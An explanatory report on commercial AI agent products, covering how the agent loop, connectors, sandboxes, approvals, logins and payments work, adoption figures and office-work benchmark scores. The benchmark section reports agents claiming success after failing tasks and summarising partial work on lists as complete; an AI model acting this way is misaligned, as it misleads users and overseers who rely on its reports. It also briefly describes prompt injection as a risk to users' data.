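# AI agents that work across applications and files: what they do, how they change professional work, and how secure they are for their users

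## What is an AI agent product, and how does it carry out a task?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, selects an action, receives the result, and uses it to select the next action until a task is done. An agent product is an agent that a company sells or gives to the public, together with the applications it works in, its permissions and its safeguards. Companies have sold such products for general office work since 2025. Customers use them to sort files, draft reports, handle email, fill in web forms and sometimes pay for things.

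A chatbot returns text, so someone who pastes in a taxi receipt gets back a date and an amount but must still open the spreadsheet, type in the figures and send the file. An agent with access to the right folder and mailbox can do those steps too. In its guide to one such product, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, Dartmouth tells users that mistakes have larger consequences when software takes real actions than when it only gives advice.

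People in the industry have used the word "agent" loosely. At a developer conference held by Anthropic, Hannah Moran defined agents as "models using tools in a loop," a definition recorded by the programmer Willison (2025). Willison later settled on a close variant, in which the model uses the tools to achieve a goal. He didn't specify that a user sets the goal, because in some systems another model does. NIST, the US standards agency, puts more weight on consequences. Its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* describes agents as systems that can plan and take autonomous actions with effects on the real world. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) requires a loop, so its definition excludes a single prompt to a model and a fixed workflow with a model in it.

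### The loop, step by step

A language model on its own can only produce text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model's output requests them. Some tools gather information, and others cause side effects. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents do, gives the examples of reading an email and making a bank transfer. A program called the harness runs a loop in which it passes the model's requests to the tools and the results back to the model.

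The arrangement is older than the products. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, credits a method named ReAct with making explicit the move from predicting an answer to choosing an action. ReAct alternated a model's written reasoning with actions and observations of their results, so the model could collect information and revise its plan.

Take an employee who is back from a work trip. A folder on the employee's laptop holds eleven photographs of receipts, and the hotel bill and two taxi receipts came by email. The employee asks an agent to make an expense report from all of these and send it to the accounts department. (Anthropic used a similar task to introduce its office agent in Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026): a spreadsheet of expenses made from a pile of screenshots.)

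The harness first assembles the context, meaning all the text and images available to the model when it chooses its next action. The employee's request is only a small part of this. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the context in Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers: general instructions for the model, a list of tools with their descriptions and inputs, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and a description of the machine it is working on. The user's message comes last. Most of these pieces are labeled with a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give them. System instructions rank above the developer's, and the developer's rank above the user's.

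The model then outputs either a request for a tool call or a final message. Here it will probably start by requesting a list of the files in the folder. The harness carries out the request, adds the eleven file names to the context and queries the model again. The model may next request to open the first photograph, the harness adds its contents to the context, and so on through the folder and the mailbox. The order is not fixed in advance, so if one photograph is too blurred to read, the model may look for an emailed copy of that receipt, or stop and send the user a question.

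In Codex, the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every round, including earlier tool calls and results. This context is therefore the agent's working memory, and an error in it carries over to every later step. If the model misreads €88 as €38 in a photograph of a dinner receipt, the total will be wrong unless something leads the model to look at the photograph again.

This kind of memory is also limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it can handle at once. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* lists a default of 500,000 tokens for one current model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Fourteen receipts will not fill that, but an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, as Bolin points out. Codex then replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version, which may lack a detail that a later step needs.

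The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as a note that the report has gone to accounts or a question for the user. This message marks the end of a turn, but even a confident one is no evidence that the sums in the report are right. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the loop as "easy to draw and hard to validate".

An agent can start a task while the employee is away from the keyboard. OpenAI lets paying users schedule tasks or set them to run whenever a certain event happens, such as a new email arriving. The agent could start the same expense report automatically on the last Friday of each month.

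### How an agent reaches other software

An agent can work with the employee's mailbox through a connector, a link to another service's programming interface (the channel through which programs use that service). To show that a request is permitted, the agent product sends the email service an access token, a digital key that lets software use an account without its password.

The usual standard for such keys, OAuth 2.0, predates agents by more than a decade. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a person who wants a printing service to fetch photos from a photo-sharing site. Before tokens, the person had to give the printing service their password. The service had to store the password, gained far more access than the job required, and kept that access until the person changed the password, which also cut off every other service that used it. With a token,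 the person signs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The printing service then receives a key with a stated scope and lifetime.

For the expense report, the employee would approve a token that lets the agent read and send mail. The token limits the types of action the agent can take, but not the purposes it can take them for. It will usually let the agent read the whole mailbox, including messages unrelated to the trip, and in practice it will let the agent send anything to anyone, not just the report to the accounts department.

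Running commands gives an agent the widest range of actions. The agent writes an instruction or a short program, and a computer runs it. In the example, the agent might write a few lines of code that convert the foreign receipts into euros, add up the columns and save a spreadsheet. Codex has a single general tool for this, which takes a command, the folder to run it in and a time limit, and returns whatever the command prints. Since a command can in principle do nearly anything the machine can do, including deleting files, makers often run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. The sandbox is often a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). It may not cover the agent's other tools. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own command tool, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their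 own limits.

Some software has no connector and can't be operated with commands. Suppose the employer accepts expense claims only through an old internal website. The agent can then resort to computer use, which means operating the computer as a person does. It takes a screenshot, works out where the buttons and boxes are, clicks, types, and takes another screenshot to see what happened. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the order of preference as connectors, then a browser, then direct control of the screen. Fetching messages from the office chat service Slack takes seconds through a connector, while going through the screen takes much longer and produces more errors.

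Computer use also differs from a connector in whose credentials the agent uses. With a connector, the email service issued a token specifically for the agent's software. On the expense website, the agent may instead work in a browser where the employee has already signed in, so the website receives its clicks and text through the employee's own session. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* presents this arrangement as a convenience for filling out forms. The agent's screenshots also capture whatever else is visible, and an action in one program can affect another. For example, Anthropic describes a link in an email that opens a browser the user never allowed the agent to use.

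A user can give the agent new abilities by installing a plug-in, an add-on package of instructions or code. A finance department, for example, might issue one with the company's rules on meal allowances and a connector to its accounting system. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, one plug-in can combine written know-how, connectors and subordinate agents, so a single installation can considerably expand what the agent can do.

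### Where the agent runs

The harness, and any code the agent writes, can run on the user's computer or on a rented one in the cloud. *ChatGPT Work*, a support page from Chico State, a Californian university, describes both versions of OpenAI's office agent. The user can switch between laptop and phone with the cloud version. The desktop version can work directly with local files and programs once the user grants permission. A cloud agent also keeps working after the user shuts the laptop, which Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* advertises as a benefit.

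In Anthropic's cloud version, each session gets its own sandbox, which the system destroys when the session ends. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through a checkpoint that the agent cannot reconfigure, and connector tokens never enter the sandbox because Anthropic's servers make the connector calls from outside it. In the local version, the harness runs directly on the user's computer, and only commands and code run in a virtual machine.

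Where an agent runs does not fully determine where its data is stored or which files it can reach. OpenAI may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally, and Anthropic's cloud agent can reach folders on the laptop through a desktop application if the user has connected those folders and the application is online. A sandbox, as Anthropic explains, limits where code runs, but not what the agent can read and do through the access it already has. If the agent writes a faulty program for adding up receipts, the sandbox keeps the damage away from the rest of the laptop. It does not stop the agent from attaching the wrong file to the email, because the email is sent through the connector.

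### Who allows each step

An approval request is a message asking the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. ChatGPT shows a card describing the application and the proposed action. Users can choose how often the agent asks. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings for asking before every action, even reading, only before changes, only before riskier actions, or never. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need review include sending messages, editing or deleting files, changing who can see something, and making purchases. Anthropic's agent asks before permanently deleting a file, whatever setting the user has chosen.

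These settings depend on someone sorting the tools correctly. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* describes a control that lets organisations require approval in each task for tools that can make changes. A tool is exempt only if its connector marks it as read-only. Most connectors that organisations build for themselves don't mark any tools this way, so the agent has to ask for approval for every tool on them.

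Suppose the employee has connected the receipts folder and the mailbox, and lets the agent read freely but requires it to ask before making changes through the mailbox. The task then proceeds as follows.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it can change | Whose authority it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The request, the maker's instructions, the list of tools | Nothing yet | The employee's account with the agent's maker |
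| Open the receipts | Photographs in the folder | Nothing by reading, though access to the folder also allows editing | The employee's permission for that folder |
| Search the mailbox | Messages that hotels, taxi firms and anyone else wrote | Nothing by searching | The employee's, through the access token |
| Calculate and write the report | Amounts already in the context | Files in the sandbox and in the folder | The employee's permission for the folder, within the sandbox's limits |
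| Send the report | The finished file and the address of the accounts department | What other people receive; a sent email is hard to take back | The employee's, through the token, after an approval request |
| End | The email service's confirmation | Nothing | None |

In every row of the last column, the agent acts with the employee's authority. The accounts department sees an email from a colleague, and under Anthropic's terms, users remain responsible for the messages the agent sends, the purchases it makes and the data it changes on their behalf. According to OpenAI, a stricter approval setting does not end the agent's access to a connected account; the user has to disconnect the account.

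### What the user stands to lose

According to Anthropic, how much harm a failure can do depends almost entirely on what the agent can read and what it is allowed to do. For the employee, the first risk is that confidential data will leak. The mailbox that holds the hotel bill also holds salary letters and things other people have shared in confidence. The agent could disclose these by attaching the wrong file or by following a prompt injection, which is an instruction that someone has planted in a document or email and that the agent treats as if it came from its user.

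The agent can also damage files and records. It may misread an amount, claim the same dinner twice because the receipt exists as a photograph and an email, or overwrite the original pictures while tidying the folder. When Anthropic launched its office agent, it warned that the software could delete local files if instructed to and might misinterpret instructions. An invented or mistaken figure in a finished spreadsheet looks like every other figure, so the accounts department will copy it into the company's books.

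An agent's access can also give control of accounts and money. Other services send their password-reset links by email, so whoever can direct an agent with full use of a mailbox may also be able to get into the user's accounts on those services. Even the expense report carries some of this risk, because the form has a field for the bank account that receives the employer's refund.

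## Which agent products are on sale, and what access do they ask for?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each offer the public a general-purpose agent, and each now has one that keeps working after the user closes the laptop or app. The first general-purpose agents, released in 2025, did one task at a time, and their makers expected the user to stay nearby.

### From one supervised task to always-on agents

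In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, an experimental feature of its Claude models, for software developers, who had to build their own programs around it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, as a finished product that subscribers could use directly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives sample requests that include a briefing on upcoming client meetings, and planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. According to The Decoder, the product merged OpenAI's earlier systems Operator, which could use websites but couldn't analyze data, and Deep Research, which couldn't interact with websites. ChatGPT agent had a virtual computer with a browser and a command line, plus connectors to services such as Gmail.

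ChatGPT agent asked for permission before any action with consequences and prompted the user to log in when a website required an account. The user could interrupt it, stop the task or take over its browser at any time. In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in.

Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in January 2026. It applies the approach of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to research, documents and other office work. Around the same time, many people began using OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that they installed on their own computers, connected to a model of their choice and messaged through chat apps.

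Later products depended less on the user being present. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced workspace agents for organizations, which continue long tasks in the cloud while their users are offline (Ubergizmo, 2026). ChatGPT Work followed that summer. It can work on a project for hours, schedule its own tasks and produce finished slides, spreadsheets and documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*.

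Meta released Muse in the US on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI released Dots on September 29. Both are personal agents that run all the time. The user names the agent and talks to it much like a contact in a messaging app. Muse also works inside WhatsApp, and a Dot can take messages through Slack and Microsoft Teams and remember what the user told it elsewhere. In late October, OpenAI began letting US Pro subscribers text with their Dot, which can also text first.

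A startup called Instinct sells a similar assistant (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Microsoft and Google have their own agents under the Copilot and Gemini names, and they also provide services for other makers' agents. Companies can run Cowork through either firm's cloud platform instead of an Anthropic account. Microsoft is also working with OpenAI so that customers can manage some of OpenAI's agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's control system for agents.

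### What "unprompted" means

With Cowork and ChatGPT Work, the user decides in advance what the agent will do and when, even for scheduled tasks. Muse and Dots can also choose when to act.

*OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His Dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) recounts an OpenAI demonstration in which the user was working through dinner, so the Dot checked the calendar and suggested two food deliveries with prices. It ordered only after the user had chosen a meal and approved the details. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* are mostly about money. A Dot might find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less,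 check the store's price-match policy, and start a refund request if the user agrees.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. The agent also takes account of friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations, even if the user has mentioned them only once.

OpenAI calls the work that a Dot does without an assignment "proactive research". During this work, the Dot has read-only access to the user's apps, so it can't send messages or change anything. Unlike an agent that opens the mailbox only when a task requires it, a Dot has to look through incoming material regularly to find anything worth suggesting, so it reads the user's mail and files even on days when the user has asked for nothing.

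### The main products compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026. Prices are for individual subscribers in the US.

| | Claude Cowork | ChatGPT Work | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker and launch | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI, September 29, 2026 | Meta, September 8, 2026 |
| Main use | Office tasks with files and documents | Long projects that end in a document, spreadsheet or slides | Ongoing errands and work | Ongoing errands, shopping and planning |
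| Where it runs | Anthropic's cloud or the user's computer | OpenAI's cloud or the user's computer | Its own cloud computer | Its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud |
| What it can reach | Folders and connectors that the user chooses; a built-in browser; the user's screen as a last resort | Connected apps, files and a browser | More than 4,000 apps through plug-ins; its own browser; the user's laptop, with permission | Email, calendar and other apps that the user connects; its own browser |
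| Acts unprompted | On a schedule | On a schedule, or when a chosen event happens | Yes | Yes |
| Signs in to websites | Yes, after the user signs in or imports cookies | Yes, through browsers where the user has signed in | Yes, with saved logins that the user approves | Yes, with logins in secure storage |
| Pays | Anthropic advertises no wallet | OpenAI designed its wallet for this product too, but began with Dots | Yes, in the US, with approval of each purchase | Yes, through Stripe's Link, after checking with the user |
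| Price per month | $20 ($17 if paid yearly), with larger allowances at $100 and $200 | Comes with ChatGPT plans | Comes with ChatGPT Plus at $20; Pro plans cost $100 to $500 | Free, with paid plans at $20 and $100 |

### Which accounts and files the agents ask for

The user chooses which of the 4,000 apps to connect to a Dot, but even one connection can give broad access. According to Dropbox's help pages, once a user links the file-storage service, ChatGPT can view, create, move, copy and delete files and folders, and create or edit links for sharing them. The user's Dropbox permissions still apply, so ChatGPT can reach whatever the user can, including folders that colleagues have shared. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026), a guide for school administrators, lists Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and SharePoint among the services that ChatGPT can both read from and write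 to.

Meta lets users choose whether Muse may only read their email or may also send messages for them. Read access is enough for a user who mainly wants warnings about bills and appointments.

A Dot runs in the cloud but, like Cowork, it can also work directly on its owner's laptop if the owner allows it.

OpenAI is also inviting users to bring more sensitive records into ChatGPT. The *ChatGPT release notes* for autumn 2026 describe connections to bank accounts, Experian credit reports, and iCloud mail and calendars, as well as a feature that explains users' connected health records. OpenAI presents these as features of ChatGPT in general, not of Dots, and several are available only in the US. Still, one ChatGPT account can now have access to someone's mail, files, calendar and finances, and the user may have connected each of them at a different time for a different reason.

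In most of these cases the agent acts under the user's name. OpenAI has begun to change that. It plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so that a user can copy the agent into a scheduling thread and have it find a time that suits everyone. Colleagues would see the agent's address among the recipients. OpenAI has also previewed specialist agents for employers, each with its own identity and credentials and one defined job, such as processing invoices. An employer could give such an agent access to the invoices and nothing else, which is hard to do when the agent uses an employee's whole account.

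### Signing in to websites

Since December 2, Dots have been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes the procedure, based on OpenAI's help pages. When the Dot asks to sign in to a site, the user picks the saved login, checks the website's address and approves. The login can come from 1Password, ChatGPT's own password manager or the phone's password manager. According to OpenAI, a password from 1Password goes to the website without being visible to the AI model.

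The user approves this once rather than at every visit, because the Dot stays signed in until the website ends the session or the user clears the Dot's cookies (small files that let a website recognize a browser). Hiding the password prevents the model from copying or leaking it, but the Dot can still use the account while signed in. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, for the user. It has not published a list of the websites that Dots can sign in to.

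Unlike a connector's access token, a saved login has no stated scope, so it lets the agent do anything the user can do on that site. Only the agent's maker or the website can set a narrower limit.

Cowork's built-in browser is separate from the user's own browser, with its own logins and tabs. The user can sign in there once for all later sessions, or carry over existing logins by importing cookies from an ordinary browser. Importing is quicker, but it weakens the separation, since the agent may receive logins for sites unrelated to the task. Meta keeps Muse's credentials in storage on the agent's virtual machine, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

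On October 22, *1Password will let you hand your data security over* (Dent, 2026) reported that 1Password was opening its service to AI agents that book or buy things for people. Meta had promised 1Password support for Muse at its launch.

### Paying

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, initially for US Pro subscribers. The user needs a Visa, Mastercard or American Express card from a US issuer. After a Dot agent fills a shopping basket, the user reviews the items and total, selects a card, and confirms with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The Wallet then pays with a token that replaces the card number, so the agent never has the card details. The card's usual rewards and its protections in eligible disputes still apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT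 Wallet* (2026).

Muse checks with the user before it buys, then pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link generates a single-use card number, covers eligible purchases against loss or damage, and guarantees returns.

Both companies currently keep a person involved in checkout, but Steele reports that OpenAI aims to give agents more control over purchases in time.

Shops also have to accept agents as customers. OpenAI asks businesses to make sure that their websites don't accidentally block agents and that their fraud checks recognize agents' legitimate purchases. Some businesses block agents deliberately. For example, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, the restaurant-booking service Resy has told customers not to use automated agents on its platform.

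Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Meta has promised to keep users' conversations away from its advertising systems, but the fee would still give it a financial reason to prefer that users' shopping searches end in a purchase.

### Prices, and who can get the products

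Dots use a lot of computing power because they work continuously, so OpenAI first offered them only to subscribers on Pro, which starts at $100 a month, and to some business customers. It called the product "compute-heavy" and said a wider release depended on making it more efficient. Two months later, it said Dots were more efficient and opened them to the $20 Plus plan. By then it was sending some tasks to cheaper models. One of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as the original model on harder everyday tasks, by OpenAI's own measurements.

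On December 2 OpenAI also brought Dots to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Regulatory approvals had delayed the release there, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*. Payment through the Wallet is still limited to the US, where Plus subscribers now have it too. Keverenge (2026) points out in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Muse does some of the same jobs for free, such as watching eBay listings or flagging emails the user might have missed.

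OpenAI is making Dots opt-out rather than opt-in for organizations. In September it left Dots off for Enterprise customers unless an administrator enabled them. Its December announcement describes them as on by default, while Ortiz reports that the change takes effect on January 13, when a free trial period ends. Staff may therefore have Dots even if their employer has done nothing to enable them.

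Meta can give Muse away because it expects to earn money from it in other ways. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts in October that Muse would eventually bring in more per user than Facebook, Instagram and the company's other apps do now, which is a few hundred dollars a year. Сизов (2026) reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that the money would come from a share of purchases and from heavy users who pay for stronger models. Zuckerberg also said that Muse would need a great deal of computing power in the near term, and that Meta expected to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient.

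### How many people use them

Muse has the clearest adoption figures. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people in the US downloaded it 10 million times in 40 days, according to a TechCrunch report that Сизов cites. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by October 21, about six weeks after launch.

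Setting up an account takes little effort, so figures for regular use are more informative. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal Meta data from a few weeks after the launch, reported that over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. The gap may partly reflect the product's design, since people can read Muse's suggestions without asking it for anything. In October Zuckerberg said that about 25% of those who had set Muse up were using it daily. If that holds for all 10 million accounts, about 2.5 million people use it each day.

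Zuckerberg said that connecting Muse to email and calendars is one of its popular uses, along with shopping. More than a quarter of engaged users who bought things through the agent spent over $200 per purchase on average. Demand was high enough that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits.

The available figures for Dots describe their potential audience. On December 2, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to the Chinese news site 新浪网's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿！OpenAI扩大Dots开放范围* (2026). The subscriber count is an upper limit on individual use of Dots, because it includes people on a cheaper plan that doesn't offer them and many who have never set one up.

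## How well do agents do professional work, and how does the work change?

The strongest agents get most parts of a long office task right, but the finished work often contains at least one mistake. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 met 94% of the grading criteria on a large set of legal assignments, but met every criterion on only 24% of the assignments. A lawyer who delegates such an assignment may skip much of the reading and drafting, but still has to find whatever is missing.

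### What the tests contain

Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark for computer use, has tasks that take a person about two minutes, and leading agents now complete about 80% of them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduced a much harder successor with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours.

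One of the new tasks resembles the expense report described earlier. The agent has to file a claim in an old reimbursement system. It must read the company's guidelines, find the right amount in messy receipts, match it to charges on a bank website, and copy the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email that changes the claim can arrive while the agent is working. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the employee can resolve, so the agent should ask before submitting. (A second AI model plays the employee and answers questions from a limited set of facts.)

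When the agent stops, a program checks the files and websites against a list of checkpoints, averaging about 27 per task. An AI judge assesses the few checkpoints that need more judgment, such as whether an email suits its context. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, while the strict score counts only tasks where the agent passed every checkpoint.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents that work through programming interfaces instead of the screen. Both authors work at Zapier, which sells software for linking business applications. The tasks come from sales, marketing, operations, customer support, finance and human resources, and use simulated versions of 47 applications. In one task, a Zoom meeting clashes with a calendar event, and the agent has to look up the company's priority policy in a spreadsheet, mark the less important meeting as rescheduled,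 and post a summary in Slack. Agents get no partial credit, because businesses don't want half-completed workflows. The grading program also fails an agent that takes harmful shortcuts, such as emailing everyone in the company to be sure of reaching the right person.

Toolathlon is similar, with 108 tasks in office work, online retail, data analysis and web research, and more than 600 tools to choose from. Other tests concentrate on documents:

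- **OfficeQA**, from the data company Databricks, has questions about old US Treasury bulletins. The agent must find the right tables and calculate with them.
- **Legal Agent Benchmark**, from the legal software company Harvey, has more than 1,200 assignments in 24 areas of law. Each gives the agent a short request, worded as a partner would put it to a junior lawyer, and a file of emails, templates and other client documents.
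- **GDPval-AA**, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The agent produces work such as slides, spreadsheets and reports.
- **AA-Briefcase**, also from Artificial Analysis, has projects that would take weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of source files.

The table lists recent top scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, and its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable is Anthropic's most capable line of models for the general public, and Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards.

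| Test | What the score counts | Top score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks with every checkpoint passed | Fable 5.1, 41.7% | September 2026 |
| AutomationBench | Tasks with every check passed | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9%; Fable 5.2, 51.4% | November 2026 |
| Toolathlon Verified | Tasks completed on one attempt | Opus 5, 80.6% | July 2026 |
| OfficeQA | Correct answers | Mythos 5, 79.0% (67.1% on a harder subset) | July 2026 |
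| Legal Agent Benchmark | Assignments with every criterion met | Opus 5, 23.6% | July 2026 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Wins in comparisons with other models | Fable 5.1, 1853 points | September 2026 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Criteria met, and a separate rating in points | Fable 5.2, 66.1%; Opus 5.5, 1800 points | November 2026 |

Scores on these tests have risen so quickly that the July figures probably understate what current models can do. The best score on AutomationBench was 9.9% when the benchmark appeared in April 2026, and more than five times that by November.

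The percentages do not show how much ordinary office work an agent can do. Shepard and Salimans made tasks harder when models found them too easy, for example by adding irrelevant records and misleading names. On a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even a small, cheap model scored 97%. OSWorld 2.0 is also a limited sample of professional work, because trained annotators wrote about 90% of its tasks after learning each field from tutorials, manuals and their own use of the software.

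### Nearly right and finished

The median assignment in the Legal Agent Benchmark has 56 criteria, so an agent that meets 94% of them misses three or four. If those misses were spread at random, the agent would meet every criterion on an assignment of that size less than 3% of the time (0.937 to the power of 56 is about 0.026). Opus 5 met every criterion on 24% of assignments, so its misses are concentrated in some of them. This would help a lawyer a great deal if there were a way to know in advance which assignments had no misses.

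Harvey also keeps an unpublished set of assignments so that developers cannot prepare for them. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 met 94.1% of the criteria on this set, slightly more than on the public set, but fully passed only 11.7% of the assignments. The share of work that a lawyer could send out without changes was half as large as on the public set.

A product can look much more capable when the test gives partial credit than under strict scoring, which counts only finished tasks. In July, Anthropic reported a 70.6% "success rate" for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0. In its September system card, after corrections to the test, it reported a partial score of 75.4% and a strict score of 39.6% for the same model, so the July figure almost certainly included partial credit. For the newest version of the test, OSWorld 2.1, the product page for Fable 5.2 gives only a partial score, 89.3%. Readers who take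 that as the share of tasks finished will greatly overestimate how many tasks the model completes.

GDPval-AA rates models by having judges compare two models' work on the same task without knowing which model produced which. The results determine each model's Elo rating, a system also used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5.1's 142-point lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in September meant that it would win about 69% of comparisons between the two. These ratings are useful for choosing between models, but the winner of a comparison may still have written a report that an employer would reject.

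AA-Briefcase has both kinds of score, and they give different results. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 met almost the same share of the criteria, 61.5% and 61.2%, but Opus 5.5's rating was 131 points higher, enough to win about two in three comparisons between them. The rating also reflects the quality of the analysis and presentation, as judged by a panel of AI models. These judges evidently preferred Opus 5.5's work, even though it met no more of the criteria.

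### The same task, three times

A business that gives an agent the same type of task every week needs to know whether the agent will succeed every time. Anthropic ran Opus 5 three times on each of Toolathlon's 108 tasks, and it succeeded in 80.6% of all attempts. It completed 79 tasks on all three attempts, 15 on one or two, and 14 on none.

Users can learn to avoid tasks that always fail. The 15 inconsistent tasks are harder to manage because a successful trial run is weak evidence that the next run will succeed. Switching to another model may not help predictably. Shepard and Salimans compared two models with almost equal scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus had solved.

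### How agents fail

In the first round of OSWorld 2.0 tests, agents usually failed because they lost track of requirements, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check their work. They rarely failed because they clicked the wrong button or wrote bad code. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them took up less than 7% of each agent's activity.

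Agents were less likely to fully complete longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison fully completed any task that would take more than 163 minutes, although partial scores stayed high. Newer models have since roughly doubled the overall strict score.

*AutomationBench* found that when models failed a task, they usually claimed in their final message to have succeeded. This may be its most important finding for someone deciding how much to trust an agent. It happened in 72% of Opus 4.7's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When a task involved a list, such as twelve emails or eight sales leads, an agent would often process only some of the items and then write a summary as if it had handled them all. Those models are now several generations old, but Anthropic still found "a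 surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

Agents also gave up too early when searching for data. They might assume that a customer's details were in the sales database and never check the spreadsheet that held them. To check that the tasks were solvable, Shepard and Salimans gave the models hints about which functions to call, but not the values to enter. With these hints, even small models scored around 80–100%. So much of the difficulty was in knowing where information was kept, which an experienced employee would remember.

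### What a score leaves out

Benchmark tasks need checkable answers, so designers remove much of the vagueness of real requests. In AutomationBench, the agent gets a single instruction and can't ask questions. OSWorld 2.0 allows questions, but only 6 of its 108 tasks specifically test whether the agent knows when to ask. A manager who writes "make this look like last quarter's report" may leave out a dozen facts that a colleague would know. Giving an agent those facts takes time, which benchmarks don't measure because their designers have already done that work.

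Checking takes time too. Suppose that writing the request takes *r* minutes, checking the result takes *c*, and repairs take *f* but are needed only in a share *q* of cases. The average time with an agent is then:

*r* + *c* + *q* × *f*

The median task in OSWorld 2.0 would take a person 96 minutes. Suppose an agent does such a task and its work needs repair 58% of the time, in line with Fable 5.1's strict score. If the request takes 10 minutes, checking takes 20 and a repair takes 40, the user spends about 53 minutes on average and saves 43. But if the user has to reopen every source to confirm the figures, and checking takes 60 minutes, the total rises to 93 minutes and the saving almost disappears. These times are only illustrative, but they show why two people with the same agent can reach opposite conclusions about it, since someone who can see at a glance whether the result is right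 saves much more time than someone who has to redo the research.

The calculation also assumes that the user finds every mistake. An agent that saves a company $30 on each of 1,000 invoices has saved $30,000, but one undetected payment of $50,000 to the wrong supplier would cost more than that. Benchmark scores don't show how much a failure would cost, because a badly formatted date and a wrong account number can each fail a task, and both failures count the same.

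In the June tests of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per task at its most thorough setting, or roughly $350 per fully completed task. GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks, but at a lower cost of about $196 per completed task. Work through programming interfaces is much cheaper. Opus 5 scored 24% on AutomationBench at $0.89 per task, or less than $4 per success.

Newer models can still be expensive at their highest settings. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 per task on the company's general index of model ability. People on a flat monthly fee don't see these costs directly, but they use up their allowance sooner. Anthropic recommends the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

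### Trying agents on a real employer's tasks

The research organization Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work, giving six models 11 realistic tasks that included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders applied the standards that Epoch uses for its employees.

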